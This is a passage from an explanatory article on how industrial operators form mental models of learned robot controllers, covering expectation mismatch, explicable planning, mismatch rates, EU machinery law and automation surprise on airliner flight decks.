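# Transparency of learned controllers to industrial operators: mismatched expectations and shared mental models

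## Learned controllers, operators and mental models

In the study of automation, transparency is the degree to which the person running a machine can tell what its controller is doing, why, and what it will do next. This is harder to tell with learned controllers, which choose a machine's actions by a rule that engineers obtained from data, demonstration or trial and error instead of writing it by hand. People who run such machines, or work beside them, still form expectations about what the controller will do. When it does something else, the result is an expectation mismatch, which on a factory floor can spoil a part or crush a hand. Researchers in human factors, robotics and AI planning have proposed several ways to align expectations and actions. Much of their evidence comes from laboratory robots, simple simulations and hand-coded automation, and it is uncertain how far it applies to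 learned controllers in working plants.

### The controller and its policy

For example, a robot arm might lift metal blanks out of a bin and set them in a press. The controller is the program that reads the arm's sensors and sends commands to its motors. A state is the parts of the situation at one moment that affect what happens next, such as the angles of the joints, how the blanks are lying and whether the press is open. An action is anything the controller can command in that state, such as picking a blank, nudging the bin or waiting. The policy is the rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action, written π(a|s). The reward function, R(s, a), defines the task by giving a numerical score for taking action a in state s.

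You, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give an example small enough to write out in full. A simulated robot and a human share a grid of four cells by three, with two broken devices, a third device that needs maintenance, and a toolbox. A state records where each of them stands, which devices work and whether the human is carrying a component, so there are 12 × 12 × 2³ × 2 = 2,304 states. The reward is +100 once every device works, −2 for almost every action along the way and −20 for an invalid one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return,

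V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. A planning program computed this robot's policy from the complete description of the task. It is therefore not a learned controller, though the vocabulary is the same.

Nobody can write out the press cell in that way, with its camera images and sliding metal, so the policy is learned instead. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, often in a simulator first, and a training program adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high return become more probable in similar states. In learning from demonstration, a person does the job, for instance by guiding the arm by hand, and the training program fits a policy that reproduces what the person did in each recorded state.

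A sensible policy can surprise an operator who doesn't know how outcomes are scored. Suppose the engineers score a properly seated blank at +1 and a jam at −20. Two blanks overlap slightly, and picking the top one straight away jams the press one time in ten. Picking then has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. If nudging the bin first cuts the risk to one in a hundred, the expected score rises to 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, minus a small penalty for the delay. A well-trained controller will therefore nudge the bin, but an operator who sees a blank within easy reach and doesn't know the penalty for a jam will expect it to pick.

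Reading the program might help an operator predict what a hand-written controller will do, since somewhere it would contain a line that makes the arm nudge overlapping blanks. A trained neural network has no such line. Its code is a short routine that multiplies the sensor readings by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the results through further layers of the same kind. The behaviour depends on the weights, of which there may be millions, and usually no single weight stands for overlapping blanks. Retraining can change every weight without changing the code. An engineer can find the network's exact action for a recorded state by running it, but the operator needs the action for a state that has not arisen yet, and that action depends on camera readings the operator does not see. Engineers may also put hand-written limits around the network, such as a stop when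 somebody breaks a light beam, and these remain readable. An operator can learn from them what the arm will not do, but little about what it will do within the limits.

### The operator's position

The operator is a non-expert only in programming and machine learning, and may know the plant better than anyone who trained the controller. For example, the operator may know which supplier's blanks arrive oily and how the press sounds before it sticks. The operator has to use that knowledge, without seeing the controller's policy, to decide when to enter the work area, when to stop the machine or take over, and when to leave it alone.

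For each of these decisions, the operator has to guess what the arm will do next. When the arm is standing still above the bin, reaching in for a dropped part is safe if the arm has finished its cycle, but if the controller is waiting for a clearer camera image, the arm may swing down a second later. When a blank is stuck, stopping the arm wastes a cycle if the arm was about to free it, but letting the arm continue may ruin a die if it wasn't.

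Human factors researchers discuss such decisions in terms of situation awareness. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) sets out the three levels defined by Mica Endsley, who introduced the concept: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen in the near future. The operator at the bin may have the first two in full, seeing that the arm is still and understanding that it has not broken down. Deciding whether to reach in depends on projection, which requires some internal picture of how the machine works that the operator can use to predict what it will do in the next few seconds.

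### Mental models in people and in teams

Such a picture is a mental model. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that the mind holds a "small-scale model" of reality, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the theory in the early 1980s. The usual definition is a knowledge structure that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. Mental models are stored in long-term memory, change slowly and omit a great deal. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* repeats Donald Norman's example of a person who presses "clear" on a calculator many more times than necessary. The habit works every time, even though the person's mental model of the calculator is wrong. The same review reports that inaccurate models can be difficult to correct, which should be a concern when a plant replaces a hand-coded controller with a learned one but keeps the same control panel.

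Norman also distinguished the system itself from the engineer's model of it in the design documents, the user's mental model, and a researcher's model of what the user thinks. A good manual can convey the engineer's model of a hand-written controller to the user. For a learned controller, the engineer's model lacks a central part. The documents can describe the reward function, the training data and the network layout, but no one ever wrote the policy down. The researcher's model is also somewhat suspect, because investigators can study mental models only through questionnaires, interviews and observed behaviour, and asking a question can direct a person's attention to something they had never considered.

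The idea of a shared mental model comes from research on training human teams. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that when team members hold similar models of their task and of one another, each can predict what the others need and will do, and so can act without waiting for a request. They allowed for up to four models in each person: of the task, the equipment, the teammates as individuals, and how the team interacts, meaning its roles and habits of communication. It is unclear which of these models should cover a learned controller. A press is equipment, but a robot arm is somewhat like a teammate if its behaviour shifts after retraining and an operator learns that behaviour by watching.

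The 1993 proposal was a hypothesis, and later studies of human teams support it fairly well. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes a field study of 71 military combat teams, in which Lim and Klein (2006) found that similarity between members' models, both of the task and of the teamwork, predicted team performance. Studies using simulated air combat and business games suggest the same. However, these findings are mostly correlations, and some experiments in the area never measured a mental model; one counted a shared display as a shared model of the task. Nancy Cooke and colleagues also pointed out that team members might all agree and all be wrong, so researchers measure the accuracy of models as well as their similarity. Accuracy also tends to go with better performance, though some studies found only a marginal effect.

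A neural network has no picture of the task in any ordinary sense, but its expectations can still be compared with a person's, whatever form they take internally. Most researchers in the field think this is the best way to measure mental models anyway. Jonker and colleagues define sharing as the extent to which two models give the same answers to the same questions. One can ask an operator what the arm will do when two blanks overlap, run the policy on that state, and compare the answers. Formal measures of mismatch build on comparisons of this kind. How Cooke's distinction applies depends on the question. If the operator is asked what the controller will do next, the policy's output is the right answer by definition, so an operator who agrees with it is also accurate. Agreement about what the arm ought to do does not show that either is right, because operator and controller may both choose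 the same bad pick.

### First-order, second-order and shared models

Roboticists have also tried to build mental models into robots. *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) sorts these attempts into first-order, second-order and shared models.

A first-order model is the robot's model of the person. The robot estimates what the person is trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function, and plans its own actions around the behaviour that should follow. One way to obtain the estimate is inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from observed actions to a reward function that would explain them. Since people are not perfectly consistent, designers commonly assume that a person takes better actions more often but not always:

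P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/T),

where Q(a) is the expected return of action a, the sum runs over all the available actions, and the "temperature" T sets how erratic the person is. If refilling the bin now is worth 1 to the operator and refilling it later is worth 0, the formula gives an 88% chance of refilling now at T = 0.5, and 55% at T = 5.

In a second-order model, the robot estimates what the person believes about the robot. The controller of the paused arm could use one to estimate the probability that the operator has mistaken the pause for a full stop, and could draw the arm back before the operator reaches in. Tabrez and colleagues cite work by Huang and others that treats people as inferring a robot's objective by watching it, so that the robot can choose the actions from which they would learn most. Second-order models bear most directly on expectation mismatch of all the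 models inside a machine, because they explicitly represent the operator's expectation.

A shared mental model is a set of compatible expectations held by human and robot. They may develop it by swapping roles during practice, through movements that reveal the robot's goal, or through explanations in words.

You et al. use the same three names with slightly stricter meanings. A robot with a first-order model assumes that the human acts without regard to what the robot might do, while a robot with a shared model assumes that everyone in the team reasons the same way. They consider both inadequate for close collaboration. In their grid, human and robot must repair a broken device together, in the same cell and at the same moment, and a human who took no account of the robot would have no reason to wait there for it. They consider the shared model's assumption typically too strong when one of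 the team is a person. They choose a second-order model, but this creates a circular problem because predicting a human who anticipates the robot already requires the robot's policy. They get around this by assuming, for the first stage of the calculation, that the human also controls the robot.

A controller can function without any of this machinery. The arm at the press may pick blanks well while representing the operator only as an obstacle or not at all, but the operator will still have a mental model of the arm.

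### Transparency, trust and the law

If transparency is the ability to predict what a machine will do, it differs from trust, which is a willingness to rely on the machine. Tabrez and colleagues report a model by Lee and See in which trust depends on a person's knowledge of what the robot is for, how it works and how well it performs, with performance appearing to matter most. Operators can therefore come to trust an arm that has made good parts for months, even if they cannot predict its next move. Conversely, they can easily predict the behaviour of an arm that jams whenever two blanks overlap, but they do not trust it. The distinction matters for reading experiments, because researchers often assess explanations by asking participants how far they trust the robot or how well they feel they understand it. High scores on these questions do not show that participants can predict the robot's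 next action, so an experimenter who wants to measure that has to ask for predictions and count the correct ones.

European law now contains a duty close to transparency in this sense. In the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), point (g) of the ergonomics section (Annex III, section 1.1.6) covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such machinery to give operators information they can understand about its planned actions, for example "what it is going to do and why". Operators here include people who install, adjust, clean or repair the machine, some of whom see it far less often than the person at the controls. The Regulation separately defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand,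 but giving a cleaner a neural network's code would hardly meet the duty in point (g).

The duty gives manufacturers some leeway. It is one of several principles they must take into account to reduce strain on the operator, and under the general part of the Annex, they need only come as near as possible to objectives that the state of the art may not allow them to meet. The definitions in Article 3 and Annex III also do not explain "self-evolving". A manufacturer that trains a network and freezes its weights before shipping the machine could argue that nothing in it evolves, although the operator has just as much trouble predicting it.

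The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. In July 2026 the European Union amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that simplifies the rules on AI. The amendment does not change the ergonomics section. It exempts machinery from the direct application of the high-risk requirements in the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, and requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, and cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

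Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machinery will lack binding AI-specific rules on matters such as data governance and quality management until 2028. It describes a hypothetical forklift driver whose automatic emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no warning or record explains the failure. The driver's expectations were mismatched because he or she expected the automatic brake to engage and it did not. A duty to announce planned actions offers little protection in such cases, because the controller has no planned action to announce.

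The Regulation also does not specify how a manufacturer should make planned actions comprehensible, but the research literature offers several approaches. In collaborative planning, the human and the machine settle the plan or practise it together, before or during the work. Role-based feedback uses messages during the work to tell people who does which step next. In policy explanation, the controller describes its own policy, as in a system by Hayes and Shah, so that the operator can predict its behaviour in new situations. In policy dictation, a term with no settled definition, either the machine or the person gives the other a rule to follow across many situations. The nearest established term is "policy elicitation", which Tabrez and colleagues use for an agent that guides people towards the best course of action, for example by telling evacuees that there is a fire in the next hallway.

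## Theory: why expectations and actions diverge

Suppose a robot inspects parts as they pass on a conveyor. Its controller chooses between inspecting a part and waiting. The policy was learned, but its behaviour happens to fit a simple rule. The robot inspects if the feed signal is on, the camera has detected a part and the part is within reach, and otherwise it waits. Each condition is a predicate, a statement about the state that is either true or false. The operator has watched the robot for months and believes that it inspects whenever it has detected a part within reach. The operator is right nearly all the time. But when the feed signal is off, the robot waits in front of a part it could inspect, and the operator doesn't know why.

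This operator is missing a variable. Operators also mispredict controllers for other reasons, and a remedy for one often does not help with another.

### Hidden variables, objectives and abilities

The operator sees only part of the state. If two states look the same to the operator but the policy acts differently in each, the operator's prediction will be wrong in at least one of them. Watching for longer does not help, because the operator cannot see what differs. A programmer who writes a rule by hand has to name its variables, so they can at least be listed in the manual. Training, however, can make a network depend on any reading it receives. In the conveyor robot's training data, for instance, parts may have sat on a stopped belt mostly when someone was clearing a jam, so inspecting them earned no reward. The policy then came to depend on the feed signal, although no engineer decided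 that it should.

The hidden variable is often a mode, a setting that persists and changes how the machine responds to other inputs. Human factors researchers call it an "automation surprise" when pilots, technicians or other users cannot tell what an automatic system is doing or how it will respond to their next input.

An operator may see every variable and still misjudge what the controller is optimising, like the operator at the press who did not know the penalty for a jam. On the conveyor, suppose the reward function gave 1 for each defect found and subtracted 0.02 for each inspection. Inspecting a part would raise the expected reward only if the chance of a defect exceeded 2%, so a well-trained controller would let parts from a reliable supplier pass uninspected. An operator who thinks the job is to inspect everything would mistake this for a fault. This misunderstanding affects the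 operator's predictions in every state where the assumed and actual objectives favour different actions, so a single correction can fix many predictions.

People also judge a machine's abilities by their own. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These may be the best moves for a car with superior sensing and steering, but a passenger who assumes the car has a human driver's abilities will think they are reckless.

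That passenger underestimates the car, but people can also expect too much of a technology. For *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what research on automation in general implies for business processes. They found that people who understand a technology poorly may overrate it and so not expect to deal with its failures. When it does fail, they tend to blame the machine and overlook their own responsibility. On the conveyor, an operator who can make out a part in dim light may assume the camera can too.

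### Experience that misleads

Experience corrects many of these errors, but only in states the operator has encountered. If a state arises on average once in 500 shifts, an operator who has worked 200 shifts has about a 67% chance of never having encountered it. In such a state, the operator can only extend a rule that worked elsewhere, and routine running seldom shows which rule to extend. While the feed is running, the conveyor robot always does what the operator expects, even though its actual rule differs from the one the operator believes it follows.

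A network also extrapolates differently from a person when it meets states outside its training data. *Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (2025) treats this difference as a neglected problem for teams of people and AI systems. A person who has seen thousands of grey parts will recognise a blue one, but a network trained on images of grey parts may miss it or mistake a grey glove for a part. The operator's prediction and the network's action are therefore most likely to diverge in unusual states, which is often when the operator has to decide whether to step in.

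Retraining a controller can make an operator's accurate mental model obsolete. Engineers may retrain the conveyor robot over a weekend and succeed in reducing missed defects, but also change what it does when two parts touch. On Monday the control panel and most of the robot's behaviour look the same. With a hand-written controller, the engineers could tell the operator which rule they had changed. With a network, they can run the old and new versions on recorded states and list the ones where the actions differ. This list is useful, but someone still has to work out what the states have in common. The most experienced operators may be the slowest to adjust, since they have the most practice with the old policy.

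### Loss of practice

Operators can also lose a good mental model simply because the machine does the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate operators leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She was writing about hand-coded automation in process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and she based her argument on earlier studies rather than an experiment.

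Her first concern was manual skill. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments and a smooth change in output, whereas inexperienced operators make the output oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. On taking over, this operator may set the process oscillating, and will then find it hard to tell whether the readings indicate a fault in the plant or their own misjudged correction.

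Operators' knowledge of the process fades too. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and according to Bainbridge they acquire process knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Vu and colleagues also list this loss of knowledge through inactivity among the long-term effects of automation.

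Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and decisions about what would happen next. An operator who has to take over from an automatic controller in seconds has no time to do this. The resulting lack of predictions is a failure of projection in Endsley's sense, and it can occur even if the operator's general understanding of the machine is sound.

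Bainbridge thought that monitoring, which is meant to keep the operator prepared, was close to unworkable. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, because it is installed to make certain decisions faster than a person and to take more factors into account. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions in the first place. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". It is surely harder with a learned controller, because there are no written rules against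 which anyone could check a decision, even afterwards.

A good controller can also hide a fault. If a valve slowly clogs, the controller opens it further to compensate, and the output stays on target until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly each shift or practise on a simulator. But she warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

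### Comparing two state machines

Around 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann proposed a way to find some of these mismatches on paper before anyone operates the machine. They describe the machine as a state machine, which lists its states and the events that move it between them. They write a second state machine for the user's understanding of the machine, based on the interface, the manual and whatever else the user has been told. Then they step through both together, looking for sequences of events after which the two differ in a way that matters for the user's task.

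Suppose the conveyor robot locks if the feed stays off for 30 seconds and will not inspect again until someone presses reset. The manual explains the feed signal but leaves out the lock. The machine has three states (ready, paused and locked), while the operator's model has only ready and paused. Both start at ready and move to paused when the feed stops. After 30 seconds the machine moves to locked and the operator's model stays at paused, which does no harm yet because the robot waits in either state. When the feed restarts, the operator's model returns to ready but the machine stays locked. The operator expects an inspection that will not come, and may lean in to see what is wrong just as a colleague presses reset.

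An engineer can do this by hand for a system with three states. For larger systems, engineers can use a model checker, a program that searches every reachable combination of states and prints the steps leading to any violation. From those steps, they could see that the panel needs a lamp for the lock or that the manual needs another sentence.

The two models do not have to be identical. If restarting the robot were always someone else's job, the manual could describe paused and locked as one state and the operator could still work just as well. Degani and Heymann's test is whether the information provided lets the user carry out the specified tasks correctly and reliably, which requires much less than knowing how the machine works.

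Their method is harder to apply to a learned controller. A network that takes camera images as input has far too many states to list, so someone must first summarise its behaviour in a few predicates, as the one-line rule does for the conveyor robot. The check then applies only to the summary. If the network also waits whenever sunlight falls on the belt, and the summary omits this, the check will find nothing wrong. The user's half of the comparison is also idealised, because it contains what the operator has been told, and after a year on the job an operator may believe something quite different.

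### Changing the behaviour or explaining it

Researchers in AI planning start from a similar pair of models but ask what the robot should do about the difference. In Kulkarni and colleagues' account, a model lists the robot's possible actions, with the conditions that each requires, its effects and its cost. The robot plans with one model and the person predicts with another, in which some of these entries are different. Both know the starting state and the goal. An explicable plan is a plan p that reaches the goal and minimises

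c(p) + δ(p, p_H),

where c(p) is the plan's cost, p_H is the plan that the person expects, and δ measures how far apart the two plans are.

No one can write δ down directly, so Kulkarni and colleagues estimate it. They compare which actions the plans contain, which actions set up the conditions for later ones, and how the states differ at each step. People then label each action in some sample plans as explicable or inexplicable, and a regression relates these labels to the three comparisons. A search program uses the result to look for more explicable plans within a cost limit. It keeps searching after it finds a first plan, because a single late action can make an otherwise expected plan less explicable, as when a car turns left, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. They tested the method on a simulated car and a physical delivery robot. In both cases a planner computed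 the behaviour from a written model, so only the measure of explicability was learned.

This approach makes the robot perform worse by its own standard. The plan a person expects may be very inefficient or even impossible for the robot, so Kulkarni and colleagues use it only as a guide. The same trade-off would apply to a learned controller if engineers subtracted a penalty λ from the reward whenever the action differed from the operator's prediction. At the press, nudging the bin scored 0.79 on average and the expected pick scored −1.1, so λ would have to exceed 1.89 before picking scored higher. The arm would then do what the operator expects, but it would jam the press one time in ten when blanks overlap.

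Bainbridge accepted a similar trade-off in 1983. She wrote that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

The alternative is to correct the person's model. In *EAGER*, a research poster on mismatched models in human-robot teams, Zhang calls the whole problem "model reconciliation" and lists properties of a good explanation. It should be complete, which in this literature means that the robot's plan is the best one in the person's corrected model. It should also be concise, and it should be monotonic, which means that nothing the person later learns about the robot's model will make the plan look wrong again. These properties can conflict, since a short explanation may omit a fact that becomes important later. Zhang also counts the effort of interpreting an explanation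 as part of the burden it imposes.

At the press, explaining the arm's behaviour looks much better than changing it. Telling the operator once that the arm nudges overlapping blanks because a jam is costly takes a few seconds and causes no jams. An explanation is less useful if the robot has to act before anyone could read it, or if the people nearby change every few minutes. Changing the behaviour also reinforces the operator's wrong model, so the operator will be less prepared when the robot eventually reaches a state where the expected action is impossible.

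Both approaches need a model of the person. Kulkarni and colleagues think designers can often build one from norms and protocols in places like factories, where people have clear expectations of how to do a task. That seems reasonable for the order of assembly steps, but less so for what an operator has come to believe about a particular robot arm. Explanation also needs a model of the robot to supply the missing facts. A planner already has one, but for a learned policy somebody must first extract a description from its behaviour.

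### Expectations that change during the task

People who watch a robot work revise their expectations as they go, whereas the account so far treats the person's model as fixed, as if they read the whole plan at once. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, illustrate this with a robot that retrieves four valuables, A, B, C and D, from a burning building while a person supervises. The person expects the shortest route, which collects them in the order D, C, A, B, and does not know that the robot is sensitive to heat. The robot's optimal plan is C, D, A, B, which avoids a long corridor near the fire. But this plan later crosses a short passage that is also near the fire, which would confuse someone who had just worked out that the robot was avoiding heat. The order C, D, B, A is slightly worse by the robot's own criteria but keeps away from the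 fire throughout, so it makes sense to someone who has watched the first step.

A measure that assumes fixed expectations ranks these two plans in the opposite order. If the state is the set of valuables collected so far, Kulkarni and colleagues' step-by-step comparison of states puts the robot's optimal plan at a distance of 0.25 from the expected one, and the plan that Hanni and Zhang prefer at 0.375. Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison of actions cannot distinguish the two plans, because both collect the same four objects.

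Hanni and Zhang represent the person's expectations as probabilities over several possible models of the robot, and update them after each action. Their equations are somewhat involved, but the main idea is Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is sensitive to heat. A heat-sensitive robot would collect C first nine times in ten, and any other robot one time in ten. After the robot collects C first, the probability that it is heat-sensitive rises to

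(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

The robot then scores each plan by how probable its actions will seem, on average, as the person sees each one. It weighs this score against the plan's efficiency. An early surprise can therefore be worthwhile if it makes later actions predictable, and a detour can count as expected once the person has seen the reason for it.

Hanni and Zhang ran a synthetic test on a standard block-stacking problem, with 16 possible robot models and ten tasks in a row. The simulated person's belief in the correct model rose steadily but slowly, because most of the models would have produced the same actions. It rose less when the researchers added up to 40% noise to the observations. They also gave human participants a taxi task and report that people revised their expectations while they watched. The controllers in these tests were planners with written models.

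The method assumes that the person sees every action and considers the correct model possible. An operator with three other machines to watch may look at the conveyor robot only once a minute. If it has never occurred to the operator that the robot depends on a feed signal, Bayes' rule can only move probability among wrong explanations, such as a dirty lens or a worn gripper.

### The mismatch rate

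It helps to have a number for how often operator and controller diverge. The mismatch rate is

m = Σ d(s) × 1[â(s) ≠ π(s)],

where the sum runs over all states s, d(s) is the share of the controller's decisions that occur in state s, â(s) is the action that the operator predicts there, and π(s) is the action that the controller takes. The last term equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they are the same. If the policy is probabilistic, the chance that the controller does something other than the predicted action replaces the 1 or 0. Kulkarni and colleagues score plans in a related way, as the fraction of actions that an observer labels explicable. Subtracting that fraction from one gives roughly the mismatch rate for a single plan, except that observers label actions after seeing them, and it is easier to call an action reasonable than to predict it.

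The following table shows the calculation of the rate for the conveyor robot, using invented frequencies. In the last column, the feed sensor has failed and always reads "off", although the belt and parts are moving as before.

| Feed signal | Part detected and reachable | Operator predicts | Robot's action | Share of decisions, sensor working | Share of decisions, sensor failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
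| On | Yes | Inspect | Inspect | 56% | 0% |
| Off | Yes | Inspect | Wait | 4% | 60% |
| On | No | Wait | Wait | 36% | 0% |
| Off | No | Wait | Wait | 4% | 40% |

The operator's expectation and the robot's action differ only in the second row, so the mismatch rate rises from 4% to 60% when the sensor fails. The policy and the operator's mental model stay the same, but the failure makes a rare state common. A low mismatch rate measured during normal operation is therefore a poor guide to the rate during a fault, because the rate depends on how often each state occurs.

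The operator's incomplete belief is also the best one available to someone who cannot see the feed signal. When a part is detected and within reach, predicting "inspect" is wrong in 4% of all decisions, while predicting "wait" would be wrong in 56%. More experience of normal running would only strengthen the belief.

An operator who knows the full rule but judges whether the feed is on by looking at the belt predicts the controller's decisions perfectly while the sensor works. When the sensor fails, this operator sees the belt running, concludes that the signal is on, and predicts 56% of decisions wrongly. The error rate falls to zero in both conditions only when the operator knows the rule and also has a lamp that shows the signal as the controller receives it. Explaining the policy and displaying its inputs are separate remedies, and here neither helps much during the fault without the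 other.

The mismatch rate also gives every mismatch the same weight. Suppose an unexpected wait does one unit of harm in lost work, so a 4% rate means 0.04 units of expected harm per decision. If the arm also moves unexpectedly towards someone's hand once in a million decisions, and we count that as 100,000 units, it adds 0.1 units per decision. The expected harm more than triples, although the mismatch rate barely changes. A plant manager would need to weight each state by the consequences of a wrong prediction, and people will disagree about the weights.

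### How much agreement a team needs

Much of this work assumes that human and machine should agree as closely as possible. *Explainable Decision Support and Justification for Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, the abstract of a workshop talk, states the usual view that productive teamwork requires people and robots to keep well-aligned models of the task and of each other's roles. Dana Kulić and colleagues broadly agree, with qualifications, in "Human-robot teams depend on alignment", a 2026 article in *Nature Electronics*. CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency and the employer of some of the researchers, summarises the article as defining alignment as a shared and up-to-date understanding of what each teammate can do, what the situation is, and who does what and when. A robot's abilities vary with context, people differ in expertise and priorities, and conditions change,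 so a team cannot establish alignment once and then rely on it. For example, the conveyor robot's operator could have understood the robot fully the day before its sensor failed, and that understanding would still have become outdated.

Kulić and colleagues also argue that more communication is not always better, because it can distract people and add to their workload. In the conveyor example, if the controller makes one decision a second and reports a reason every time the robot waits, the operator receives 1,584 messages an hour while everything is working. Restricting the messages to waits in front of a reachable part reduces them to 144, which is still too many for anyone to read. A single alert when the signal reads "off" while the belt is moving would be more useful than all of them. Checking a machine also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed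 worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

How closely human and machine must agree probably depends on how closely their work is connected. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) draws this view from research on human teams, where the need for shared awareness varies with how much members' tasks depend on one another. Two people carrying a table need to predict each other from moment to moment, while the conveyor operator may only need to know when the robot will move and when it has stopped doing its job. The paper also notes that this research assumes repeated interaction improves alignment by correcting errors, and it raises the question of how well ideas developed for human teams and more predictable machines apply to AI that acts more independently. Retraining gives some reason for doubt,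 because it can change a controller's behavior over a weekend, so that expectations the operator spent months correcting are wrong again.

Complete agreement between the operator's predictions and the robot's actions might even hide a fault. A few minutes after the feed sensor fails, the operator may notice that the robot never inspects anything and start to predict that it will always wait. The mismatch rate then falls to zero while every part goes by uninspected, and the operator is no longer surprised by the behavior that could have led them to the broken sensor. An operator therefore needs both a prediction of what the robot will do and an expectation of what it ought to do, and should keep that expectation even after learning to predict the robot's actions.

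Kulić and colleagues say that an important next step is to measure alignment itself and to determine when misalignment matters and how much alignment different tasks require. For the conveyor, this would mean finding out whether a 4% mismatch rate does any harm, and how long a 60% rate can last before an operator acts on it.

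## Accident reports, workplace studies and interviews

Airlines, mines and factories seldom measure how often people mispredict what a machine will do. They usually learn of a mismatch when somebody reports a surprise or two vehicles collide. The best-documented cases involve hand-coded automation, so they are better evidence about how people form expectations than about how learned controllers behave. These cases have the advantage of involving people who were doing their ordinary jobs, often with years of experience, and who had something to lose if they guessed wrong.

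### Automation surprise on the flight deck

Much of the research on automation surprise concerns airliners of the 1980s and 1990s. Their pilots often fly by instructing a flight management system, a set of computers that can steer the aircraft along a whole route using rules that engineers wrote by hand. The pilots type the route into a keyboard unit with many pages of data, or dial a single target, such as a new altitude, into a separate panel. The system then works towards the target in one of several modes, and labels on a display show which modes are active. It can also change mode without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

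In 1986 and 1987, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots. Of those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put similar statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and got much the same ratings. They also asked the pilots to describe specific surprises. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours.

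In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not update the cruise altitude in the keyboard unit. The autopilot, automatic throttles and descent mode were all on, so the pilots expected the aircraft to descend when it reached the starting point marked on the display. It stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

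In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the descent path the system had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate what it would do. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes pilots had not commanded. For example, if a climb or descent at a fixed rate takes the airspeed outside its allowed range, the system switches modes, and the rate can change dramatically. Another 54 reports concerned rejected data entries. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at the time, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. A learned controller could cause similar trouble if a plant retrained some of its machines and not others.

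Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over 15 sessions on a training simulator. The pilots learned the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many had gaps in their understanding of how the parts of the system work together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one. Experienced pilots may never fill such gaps, because they can work around them. They tend to use a few familiar modes, and when busy they switch from the keyboard unit to the simpler panel.

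These figures count individual accounts and do not give rates. Sarter and Woods sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots, and 85% did not reply. If 55% of the respondents were still being surprised, the share among all 887 could be as low as 8% or as high as 93%, depending on how many of the non-respondents were too. The frequency of surprises is even less certain. The respondents had about 127,000 combined hours on the aircraft, so 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes works out at one every 4,550 hours. But the respondents were giving examples, not listing every case. If they described one case in a hundred, the true figure would be about one every 45 hours.

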